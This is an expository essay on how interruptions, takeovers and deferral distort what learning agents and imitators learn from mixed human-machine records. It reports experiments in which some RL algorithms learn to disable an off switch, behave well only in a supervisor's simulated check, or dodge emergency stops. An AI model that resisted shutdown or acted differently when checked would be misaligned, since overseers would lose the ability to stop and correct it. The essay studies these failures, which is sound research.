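Who caused a stop matters if the robot has a reason to go indoors. Suppose the robot is five steps from its charger, reaching the charger is worth 10, and γ is 0.9. Driving there is worth 0.9^5 × 10 = 5.9. If a human stops the robot on a rainy day and takes it indoors, it reaches the charger in one step, which is worth 9. If the robot stops by itself, it loses a step, and the value falls to 5.3. If humans caused more than about 16% of the stops in the log, Q-learning assigns stopping a higher value than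 driving. On the next dry day, the robot stops in the yard and nobody comes to take it in. Each failed stop lowers the estimated value of stopping, but each rescue in the rain raises it again.

The designers could avoid this by having the red button make the robot drive itself indoors. Every executed action would then be one the robot could have chosen, with the same result. Orseau and Armstrong's examples of interruption policies, such as stepping away from a cliff, are of this kind.

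Software agents raise the same problem when operators undo their work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through a mechanism the agent cannot tamper with. Whoever controls the execution environment is also responsible for reverting the agent's effects on it when necessary. If an agent deletes a customer's files and an operator stops the agent and restores the files from a backup, a log of only the agent's actions will show a deletion followed by intact files. An agent that learns from this log will underestimate the harm of deleting files when no operator is there to restore them. The log should therefore record the restoration as a separate action by the operator.

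### Two cars on a narrow road

Interrupting one machine can also distort what another, uninterrupted machine learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car is rewarded for arriving quickly and penalized for driving too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because the reward for the extra speed outweighs the small penalty. Adam is then afraid to brake even when snow makes it necessary.

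El Mhamdi and colleagues call a learning rule neutral if it meets two conditions:

- The update formula does not depend on the interruption probability θ.
- Given the state, the actions of all the agents and their current Q-values, what the agent records at each step is independent of θ.

Q-learning meets both conditions because it records only the state, action, reward and next state. Sarsa doesn't meet the second because it also records the next action, which a human may have forced.

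This neutrality is a property of the learning rule, but Q-learning has it only if the environment is causally neutral. The proof assumes that interruptions affect rewards and next states only through the choice of actions. If pedestrians were more likely to step in front of a car driven by a human, the result of driving on would depend on who was driving, and Q-learning would no longer be neutral.

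A neutral rule is enough when every agent can see what all the others do. It is not enough for independent learners, which see only their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if their choices match. A supervisor tries to force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. Suppose that the second agent currently prefers 1 and chooses at random with probability ε. If the first agent chooses 0, it earns the reward with probability

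(ε/2) × (1 − θ),

because the second agent has to be both exploring and free from interruption. With ε = 0.2, the probability is 10% if nobody interrupts and 1% if θ = 0.9.

A difference that seems to depend on who acted may come from an action missing from the record. In this case, the first agent makes the same choice in the same state, but the result depends on whether a human has taken control of something. The difference would disappear if the first agent could see the other agent's choice.

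As a remedy, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent, after each step, whether any agent was interrupted, and having the agents discard the interrupted steps. They prove that the remaining steps have the same transition probabilities as a record without interruptions. Without the signal, the agents could not tell which steps to discard, so independent learners need to be told who acted to keep that from affecting what they learn.

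Discarding every step in which any agent was interrupted leaves less data as the number of agents grows. If 20 cars each have an independent 5% chance of interruption at every step, only 36% of the steps remain.

Deleting interrupted steps can also introduce selection bias. The proof assumes that, given the state and everyone's actions, whether someone interrupts does not depend on what happens next. Drivers often violate this assumption. Suppose that a car skids one time in ten when it brakes hard on ice, and the driver takes over whenever a skid begins. If engineers delete those steps, hard braking on ice never causes a skid in the remaining data. El Mhamdi and colleagues give an abstract version, in which removing every transition into a state makes the agent treat that state as unreachable.

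### Off switches and whisky

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis beyond interruptions. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. The resulting modified-action Markov decision process can represent a supervisor's override, a damaged motor, or an inspector who examines the whole policy before allowing a step. They call π the virtual policy, and they call the rule that describes the executed actions the empirical policy.

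The next state still depends only on the executed action. *Discovering Agents* (2022) shows this in a causal graph where the agent's decision affects the state only through a variable for the possibly overridden decision. To represent the human who carries the robot indoors, the graph would need another arrow from the human to the state.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, several definitions of the best policy agree. They come apart when something modifies the agent's actions:

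- **Reward maximisation** looks for the policy that earns the most in practice, with all modifications included. Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and favour those that score well, have this objective.
- **Bellman optimality** is the objective of Q-learning. It assumes that the best action will come next, so P_A does not appear in its equations.
- **Virtual policy value** takes the next action from the agent's own policy, like Orseau and Armstrong's repaired Sarsa. It leads to the same policy as Q-learning.
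- **Empirical policy value** takes the next action that is actually carried out, like ordinary Sarsa. It allows for modifications in later steps but ignores any modification of the present action. In some environments, no policy satisfies it.

Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently to modifications because their updates use different next actions. Earlier researchers had suggested that Q-learning ignores modifications because it learns off-policy, while Sarsa learns on-policy. But the repaired algorithm, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy and should learn the same policy as Q-learning.

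Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on the way to its goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards many of the agent's moves are random. They ran each algorithm 15 times, training it for 100 million steps per run.

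| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The agent should neither disable the off switch nor drink the whisky, and no algorithm avoided both. (Virtual Sarsa's result for the off switch is less certain, because individual runs moved back and forth between disabling the switch and leaving it alone.) The two tasks have the same mathematical form, in which something replaces the action that the agent chose, and the equations don't distinguish legitimate supervision from damage. An algorithm that ignores replacements therefore leaves the off switch alone but also overlooks what the whisky does, while one that takes them into account avoids the whisky but disables the switch.

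The designers can supply that distinction by choosing which action to log. They record the executed action for the off switch and the action the agent originally chose for the whisky. The random moves then become part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning can learn that a drunk agent that chooses "left" often goes somewhere else. In a system with both kinds of replacement, designers must know at each step what changed the action. Langlois and Everitt add that this approach works only if the modification depends only on the state and the agent's action probabilities in that state.

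Their third experiment falls outside that limit. A supervisor checks the agent's policy in an imperfect simulation and aborts the real task if the agent misbehaves in the simulation. Because of a flaw in the reward function, misbehaviour increases reward in both the simulation and the real task. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa misbehaved in both, so the supervisor stopped them. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervised task. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaved well in the simulation and misbehaved in the real task. All 100 runs gave these results. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring Q-learning agents are the most desirable, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward function is wrong.

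Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible. The evolution strategies, which belong to this family, were not safely interruptible in their standard form. Robot designers sometimes want the opposite and train machines to avoid human corrections, but this can also fail. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lunar lander that avoided emergency stops by staying away from the ground.

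### When the override stays in the agent's memory

A table of Q-values does not record how the agent reached its present state, but many newer agents have a memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated drones that fly through traffic using a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary of past observations at every step. A supervisor sometimes steers for a second or two and then hands back control. The simulated physics responds to a steering command in the same way whoever gives it. Yet some drones crashed or failed to arrive after an override when they had succeeded in otherwise identical flights without one.

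An override changes both the drone's position and its memory. To test the effect of memory alone, Conrad and colleagues replayed an uninterrupted flight and inserted the memory from the matching interrupted flight at the point where the drone had regained control. The drone's position and current observation stayed the same, but the collision rate rose by 4.6%.

The harm came from manoeuvres that the network would not have made, so it is not an actor effect. The standard network receives the executed commands but no marker for who gave them. Its memory would have been the same if the supervisor had given exactly the commands that the network would have chosen.

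Information about who acted nevertheless helped. Conrad and colleagues built three networks that also received their own last proposed command and a flag for whether a supervisor had replaced it. The best results were 74% fewer collisions after handback and 69% fewer missions lost because of an override. These networks also processed the command and flag separately from the other observations, so the flag may not account for all of the improvement. Simply erasing the memory at handback made collisions more frequent. In a smaller test, one human operator interrupted 40 flights with each network. About 65% of flights with the standard network failed although the uninterrupted version succeeded, compared with 21% to 25% with the new networks.

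The training method also uses the query record. When a supervisor replaces a command, the part of the algorithm that adjusts the policy ignores the network's unused proposal, so the proposal gets no credit or blame for the results of the supervisor's command. The part that estimates future rewards still learns from the whole flight, including the interrupted steps.

### Games in which the human also chooses

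The supervisors so far have followed fixed rules. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the human is a second player. At each step, a fixed, pretrained policy proposes an action. The AI chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati rule out overrides when the AI plays so they can study what makes an AI defer voluntarily.

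As in Kosoy's scheme, the same transition kernel T applies to the executed action, whoever chose it. Asking and overseeing directly affect only the rewards, which each of them reduces.

Some of the results would hold without this assumption. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the human is no worse off if the AI benefits from playing where it used to ask. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both players the same reward. Their expected total rewards are then equal, however the environment treats overridden actions.

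Their bound on task performance does require causal neutrality. Suppose each human correction reduces performance by at most ε compared with letting the pretrained policy continue. The total loss is then at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε if γ = 0.99. The calculation uses the same T for corrections as for the AI's own actions. If customers resent a human stepping in halfway through a conversation, a correction could reduce performance by far more than ε, even if the same action would have been harmless coming from the AI.

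In their main experiment, Overman and Bayati turned 144 office and household tasks involving software tools into such games. Two separately trained versions of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the AI and the human. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky decision points and 3.9% of the safe ones. The rules made a step safe whenever the AI asked and the human oversaw it. The experiment therefore shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but it could not have detected an actor effect. Overman and Bayati describe testing with real human overseers as important future work.

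*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides. In its example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the operator cannot see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. A safe grab is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty, so the robot does not ask, and the stack falls. If both knew that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it when it asked.

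In this model, too, outcomes depend on the executed action and the hidden hazard, whoever chose the action. But who chose it is evidence about the operator's preferences. Only she knows how much she values speed and safety, and the AI learns about this mainly by seeing when she overrides it and what she does instead. A Q-learner that treated her "stop" as its own action would learn what stopping leads to but nothing about what she wants.

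Orseau and Armstrong could ignore that information because they assumed that the designers had already written a correct reward function, so the agent would learn nothing about the task from an interruption. Tong's AI can learn from an override because it does not know the reward function. Even in a causally neutral environment, whether an agent should ignore who acted depends on how much its designers trust the reward function they gave it.

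## Learning from records that mix human and machine actions

Much of what informed people do is evidence of what they want or know, as the operator's override was in Tong's warehouse. A visitor who sees a nurse hurry to a hospital bed can guess that the patient there needs help, but learns nothing about a patient's needs from their own decision to walk to a bed at random. A program that learns from the nurse's actions and then adds its own to the same record can easily mistake its own actions for the same kind of evidence.

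### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem using an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and she opens a box. In the paper, she always opens the right one. Suppose instead that she does so 90% of the time, and that a learner has many records showing which box she opened and what was inside, but not what she knew beforehand.

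Write θ for the box with the prize, which is equally likely to be box 1 or box 2. If the learner watches the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 90%.

Now the learner opens box 1 itself. It does not know where the prize is, so its choice cannot depend on θ and is no evidence about it:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 50%.

A model trained only on the expert's records learns that the prize follows "box 1" 90% of the time. If it chooses box 1 and adds the choice to its history in the same format as the expert's, it will assign a 90% probability to finding the prize but find it half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. More records would not help, because the expert would still find the prize 90% of the time.

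The general formulas also take in the outcome o that follows the action:

- the expert chose a: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- the learner chose a: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The last factor is the same in both lines because a box's contents don't depend on who opens it. The lines differ only in P(a | θ), the evidence that the choice itself gives about θ.

The boxes are causally neutral as long as the history includes the prize's location. In a record that omits the location, the expert finds the prize 90% of the time when opening box 1 and the learner 50% of the time, which looks like an actor effect of 40 percentage points. The difference is entirely a selection effect, because the expert opens box 1 mostly when the prize is there.

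### How a losing choice can confirm itself

Opening a box ends the delusion at once, but the delusion can last much longer when outcomes are noisy. In a simulation by Ortega and colleagues, an expert plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

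Suppose a learner plays machine 3 and treats this choice as if the expert had made it. The choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine does not pay out, the loss divides the odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the learner's belief that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33% despite the loss. A learner that treats its choice as do(a) updates only on the loss, so its belief falls to about 8%.

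Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of learner three times for 20 plays. Two of the three learners that took their own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine, and one played it 19 times. All three learners of the other kind ended up mostly playing the best machine. Three runs of each are weak evidence on their own, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids this mistake because it does not count its own actions as evidence. A learner may therefore need a record of its queries even when nobody else responds differently depending on who acted.

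### Why the expert has to be present

A learner cannot work out from a query record how to continue after its own actions if every example it has seen continues after the expert's actions. Ortega and colleagues propose training with the expert present. At each step, the learner predicts the expert's action and draws its own action from that prediction. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then names the action she would have taken. The training procedure penalises the learner if it gave that action a low probability, and the game continues from the learner's own action. Over many games, the learner finds the prize behind only half of its uninformed choices, so it learns not to treat those choices as evidence of where the prize is.

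Recorded games cannot replace the expert. If she opened box 1 in a recorded game and the learner chooses box 2, the record does not show what would have happened next. The learner also cannot switch to a game in which she opened box 2, because the prize in that game was probably in box 2.

Some later methods need less of the expert's time, or none. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) recommends training on records first, then fine-tuning in live interaction. Learning the rules of a game or the grammar of a language takes the most data, which the records can supply, and removing the delusion later takes little further training. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) adds a separate model that estimates the hidden fact. The imitator learns to act on these estimates, and after deployment the same model keeps estimating the fact from what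 the imitator observes.

The delusion matters less if observations soon reveal what the expert knew, so Ortega and colleagues expect it to be negligible in many practical tasks. They expect it to be serious when observations are ambiguous and the learner cannot collect more, as when a chatbot guesses what is on a menu and then treats its own guess as evidence.

### Brake lights and copied actions

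An imitator can also go wrong even when it sees everything it needs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees only the road. The other also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. When this network drives, it does not brake until the light comes on, which happens only once it brakes.

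A network that simply repeats the previous action can do very well in testing. If a driver starts or stops braking once every 50 steps, the network predicts the driver's action correctly 98% of the time. It is wrong only when the driver responds to a change on the road. When the network itself drives, the previous action is its own, so if it starts with the brake off, it never brakes.

To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained imitators on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. In one version, the input included the previous action, for instance as a small number in a corner of the game screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Both versions predicted unseen demonstrations almost perfectly, but the imitators that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even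 though they predicted the expert better. Testing on more of the expert's records would not have exposed the problem, because the expert chose the previous action in those records too.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that showed the same pattern. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not. But it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although the number of collisions varied widely.

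As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network that works with any subset of its inputs. They then try different subsets on the task and favour those that earn the most reward. On the two control tasks, this method found the right inputs within tens of attempts. Asking the expert about selected situations was less effective and did not help in the Atari games. In all these tests, the researchers had added the misleading input themselves.

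Later researchers found the problem in more natural settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on imitators that see recent history and repeat the expert's previous action. Knowing in advance that the previous action causes the problem allows a simpler remedy, which needs only recorded demonstrations. Hiding that action may not be enough, however. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone controller that copied its last velocity command. When its designers withheld the command, the controller relied on the drone's measured velocity instead.

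Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* and conclude that each case has needed its own fix and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works in another case. The general remedy is DAgger, a labor-intensive method in which an expert labels the situations that the learner itself gets into. Researchers also disagree about the diagnosis, and some blame the shift in situations once the learner is in control rather than confusion about causes.

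On either account, there is no actor effect, since the car responds to the brake the same way whoever presses it. The imitator's failure is a selection effect, because it occurs in situations that the imitator's own driving creates and the human's records rarely contain, such as approaching a pedestrian with the brake still off. This failure differs from the delusion about the boxes because the pedestrian is visible, so better data could teach the imitator what to look for.

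### When people take the controls of a robot

Asking an expert to label every situation is slow, so robotics researchers often have an operator watch the robot and take over when it goes wrong. The log then contains the operator's steps during the takeover and the robot's steps before and after it. HG-DAgger, a method from 2019, trains the robot to copy the operator's steps.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examines how good those steps are and when they occur. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps, including about 40,000 under human control. The researchers compared these with a separately trained reference policy. Taken one at a time, the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its other actions, but its progress towards the goal had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps.

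The study's protocol may explain part of this pattern, since it had participants step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. But much of the timing remains unexplained. A rule that predicts a takeover whenever progress stalls correctly predicted 61% of the interventions in data set aside for testing, but only 17.5% of its takeover predictions were correct. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that timing depends on several features of the robot's motion, and that many people intervene very late.

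The operator's steps therefore come disproportionately from situations where the robot is stuck. Comparing what happens after human and robot steps in the log would make the humans look worse than they are, just as the online lender's callers looked worse after an improved AI had collected from the easier borrowers.

The corrections were also far from perfect. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps needed to reach the goal after that action by the number needed after the best action, so higher scores are worse. The average score was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the operator left the robot further from the goal. Depending on the participant, the operator's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections. Humans produced both the corrections and the demonstrations, so the gap between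 their scores isn't due to whether a human or a machine acted. It comes at least partly from operators having to continue from a bad position they didn't create.

### What the training labels assume

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains its robots with a method called Recap, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe. The robot runs on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Recap has three steps:

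1. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an operator correcting it, and a person records whether the attempt succeeded. Each step costs 1 point, and a failed attempt costs a large penalty at the end.
2. A value function V learns to predict the remaining points from the camera images. For a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps left.
3. The method estimates the advantage of each action, which is the reward over the next N steps plus the change in V over those steps. If it exceeds a threshold, the training example receives the label "positive", and otherwise "negative". When the robot works, its model receives the label "positive" and so produces the kind of action that went with good progress.

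Operators' corrections always receive the label "positive", whatever their estimated advantage. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but they acknowledge that a takeover is disruptive and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same rule to humanoid robots in shops. If operators performed like the participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, the rule would label many movements away from the goal "positive", though professional operators with better controls probably do better.

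Recap roughly halved failures and more than doubled tasks completed per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry. In box assembly, the robots collected 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds, and completions per hour doubled. But without any corrections, T-shirt folding also became 50% faster, and the robot reached a 97% success rate on a stricter version of that task. The gains therefore show that the whole method works, but not how much the corrections or their labels contribute.

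Takeovers can also distort the value function, which may learn from whole episodes, including the parts under human control. Suppose a robot with a jammed peg recovers by itself 20% of the time. An operator takes over in half of these cases and always finishes the job. The log then shows a success rate of 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60% after a jam. This is correct for a robot with that operator but three times the rate for a robot working alone. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their data mix human behavior with that of earlier versions of the robot.

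*ROVE* (2026), a method from XPENG Robotics, handles this differently. Its operators control a humanoid robot by moving their own bodies, which they first have to align with the robot's pose. In the first moments after a takeover, even skilled operators hesitate or pull back a hand. At the end of this adaptation stage, ROVE applies a 500-point penalty, the same as for a failed attempt. The value function learns that the steps before the penalty led to failure, while the operator's later steps get credit for completing the task.

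Over three rounds, ROVE raised the success rate for erasing a whiteboard from 45.0% to 80.0% and for putting bread in a toaster from 56.7% to 86.7%. Its average success rate was higher than Recap's. The robot trained with HG-DAgger did worse than one trained only on ordinary demonstrations, and it often hesitated, presumably because it had copied the operators' hesitation.

Researchers also use the steps before a takeover as evidence. *OopsieRecover* (2026) treats a fixed number of these steps as signs of a failing behavior and the operator's steps as the preferred continuation. Wang's comparison in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) showed that the operator's corrections were particularly useful for inferring the goal, while the behavior before a takeover helped predict when people would correct the robot. But if people intervene late, a short window before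 the takeover may contain only the consequences of a mistake.

| Method | Robot's steps just before a takeover | Operator's steps |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Copied as demonstrations |
| Recap | Labelled by estimated advantage | Always labelled "positive" |
| ROVE | Count as leading to failure | Count as leading to failure until the operator has adapted |
| OopsieRecover | Evidence of a failing behavior | Preferred continuation |
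| Q-OIL | Earn only the ordinary reward | Earn a bonus and are lightly imitated |

### A bonus that rewards getting stuck

Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections as hints about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, gives each human-controlled step a bonus. An ordinary value function would pass this bonus back to earlier steps, including the mistakes that caused the takeover. Suppose completing a task earns 1, the bonus is 0.5, a takeover lasts 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.99. The bonuses are then worth about 9 at the start of the takeover, so the robot would do better by getting stuck than by finishing the task.

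Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions. Q_task learns only from the task reward r, and Q_opt adds the bonus but relies on Q_task for everything that follows:

- Q_task(s, a) is trained towards r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)
- Q_opt(s, a) is trained towards r + b × [1 if a human acted, otherwise 0] + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The robot chooses actions according to Q_opt. A human-controlled step gets a bonus, but the steps before it get none of it. The method needs the query record to award the bonus, but it also has to keep that information from affecting earlier steps.

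On a two-armed robot, Q-OIL completed 50% of attempts to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, while a method that combined ordinary reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections completed none. For pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the success rates were 70% and 30%, from ten attempts each. Q-OIL also needed fewer human-controlled steps during training. When the researchers removed the separation between the two value functions in simulation, performance fell as the bonus grew.

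### When the robot's own plan hides the reason for a correction

Guo and colleagues leave the robot's main model unchanged and train a small module that adds a correction to each action. Its training target is the difference between the operator's action and the one the main model intended:

correction = operator's action − main model's action.

Guo and colleagues prove that giving the module the main model's proposed action as an input defeats the purpose of learning only a correction. If the main model proposes moving the gripper 5 mm and the operator moves it 2 mm, the correction is −3 mm. A module that receives the 5 mm as an input can subtract it, so all that remains to learn is the operator's full movement of 2 mm. The small module then has to learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers.

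In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the main model succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a module that received the main model's action lowered the success rate to 40.0%, while adding one that received only the size of the intended step raised it to 95.0%. On a real robot that inserts plugs into sockets, two hours of takeovers raised success from 10.0% to 53.3% over 30 attempts. HG-DAgger reached 20.0% with the same amount of human work.

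The records also reflected the operator's speed. People slow down for fine adjustments, and a module trained on their raw movements learned to slow down too. Guo and colleagues therefore kept the operator's path but replaced the operator's step length with the main model's. Without this change, the success rate in the simulated task was 77.5%.

When nobody intervenes, their method treats the robot's action as acceptable. If operators wait for progress to stall before taking over, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, the method can treat the original mistake as acceptable too.

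None of the problems so far is an actor effect. The operator acts in different situations, moves differently or finishes what the robot started, but objects respond in the same way to the same movement. A takeover system can create an actor effect, though. The controller in *ROVE* smooths the operator's commands to prevent a sudden jerk when control switches. If a log stored the commands before smoothing, the same command could lead to different movements depending on whether the operator or the robot issued it. Engineers could avoid this by logging the robot's actual movements.

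### A physician who sees more than the machine

Takeover methods are meant to produce a robot that no longer needs its operator. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that a machine may still need a human's judgement even after it has learned exactly how its environment works.

In their invented example, a hospital automates a treatment decision. The machine sees whether a patient's corticosteroid level is low or high. The physician also sees the patient's mood and economic circumstances, which the machine cannot access for privacy reasons. These hidden facts affect both the patient's response to the drug and the physician's decision. Zhang and Bareinboim chose the numbers so that the physician always picks the worse option. Their probabilities imply the following chances that a patient is healthy after a visit:

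| Decision rule | Low corticosteroid | High corticosteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 55% | 45% |
| Never treat | 55% | 45% |
| Follow the physician | 25% | 15% |
| Do the opposite of what the physician intends | 85% | 75% |

Without the physician, the machine has no basis for choosing between treatment and no treatment at a given visit. With her, it can do very well, because her intention reveals the hidden facts even though she uses them badly. A machine that knows the probabilities can take this into account by comparing

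P(healthy | corticosteroid level, physician intends x′, do(x))

for each treatment x. It treats her intention x′ as evidence and its own choice x as do(x), as the formulas for the two boxes require.

The physician's past records would mislead a machine that expected the same results from its own treatment. Of the patients with a low level whom she treated, 25% were healthy afterwards, but 55% would be if the machine treated all such patients. The drug works the same way whoever prescribes it, so the difference of 30 percentage points is a selection effect, which arises because she gives the drug to the patients it helps least. Her records would make the machine too pessimistic, whereas the expert's records in the boxes example made the learner too optimistic.

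Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy that uses the human's intention is never worse than the best policy without it, and that the two are equally good if the human's decision depends only on things the machine can observe. In their simulation, the machine earned a total reward of about 19,650 when it consulted the physician. Without her, it earned 12,162, hardly more than the 12,147 from random treatment. The physician alone earned 4,649. When the machine consulted her in at most 10%, 50% or 90% of decisions, it earned about 13,000, 15,600 and 18,700, respectively.

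Cohen and colleagues' imitator could safely ask the human less often as it learned, because it had access to the same history as the human. The hospital's machine would lose most of its advantage if it asked the physician less often. Its advantage also depends on the physician continuing to decide as she did before. If she learned that the machine does the opposite of what she recommends, she might well start recommending something else.

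## Experts who know that the machine handed them the case

The hospital's machine depended on the physician continuing to decide as she had before. Research on learning to defer makes a similar assumption about the radiologists, content moderators and other experts who receive a machine's difficult cases. The machine is a classifier, a program that assigns each case to a category, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". Engineers train it together with a rule that passes some cases to an expert.

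*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method. Older systems passed a case to the expert whenever the classifier was unsure. Madras and colleagues argued that the rule should also depend on how good the expert is. In their example, a classifier for skin cancer is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the classifier should decide those cases itself, however unsure it is.

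### The combined loss

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, analysed a version that later papers often use. For a case x, let y be the correct answer, h(x) the classifier's answer and m the expert's. The rule r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if the classifier keeps the case. The combined loss is the average over all cases of

(1 − r(x)) × [1 if h(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0] + r(x) × [1 if m ≠ y, otherwise 0].

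A wrong decision therefore counts as one error, whether the expert or the machine made it. The expert's chance of being right on case x is e = P(m = y | x). The best rule defers to the expert when e is at least as high as the probability of the most likely category.

A computer cannot easily minimise a count of errors, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as an extra category and train a network on a smoother loss:

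−log p(y | x) − [1 if m = y, otherwise 0] × log p(defer | x).

The second term rewards deferral only on training cases that the expert got right. When the loss is at its minimum, the network gives "defer" a score of e/(1 + e) and gives each ordinary category its true probability divided by 1 + e. The best rule is then to choose the option with the highest score.

### Where the expert's accuracy comes from

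To learn e, engineers need an expert's answers to the training cases. They usually have people label every case, with no classifier involved. Mozannar and Sontag assume that these answers depend only on the case and its correct category, so r does not affect m. Madras and colleagues call the decision-maker a "fixed, unknown black-box", and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) still defines the expert as "a fixed predictor".

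The labels show how often the expert is right when a researcher asks. The rule needs

P(m = y | x, do(defer)),

the expert's chance of being right when the system passes on the case. The two are equal only if experts treat a case from the machine as they treated the same case in the labelling session. The early tests could not have revealed a difference. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts and labels from existing collections.

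Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write that most research still assumes an expert of fixed reliability. Their method lets reliability change over time, because experts get tired. They cite a workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of cancer-free mammograms that readers correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system uses whether the expert was right about the last deferred case, so it might capture part of an expert's reaction to deferral. But the equations let the expert's accuracy depend only on the case and the time, and the experiments use simulated experts.

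### A gain of five points that becomes a loss

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to look for fractures in 5,000 X-rays, and the rule defers 1,000 of them to a radiologist. The classifier would get 85% of these right. The radiologist got 90% of them right when she labelled the whole collection earlier. In use, each deferred X-ray arrives with the message "The AI was unsure about this image". She starts to distrust her first impressions and gets only 80% right.

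| Who decides the 1,000 deferred X-rays | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Classifier | 850 |
| Radiologist, as measured during labelling | 900 |
| Radiologist, after reading the message | 800 |

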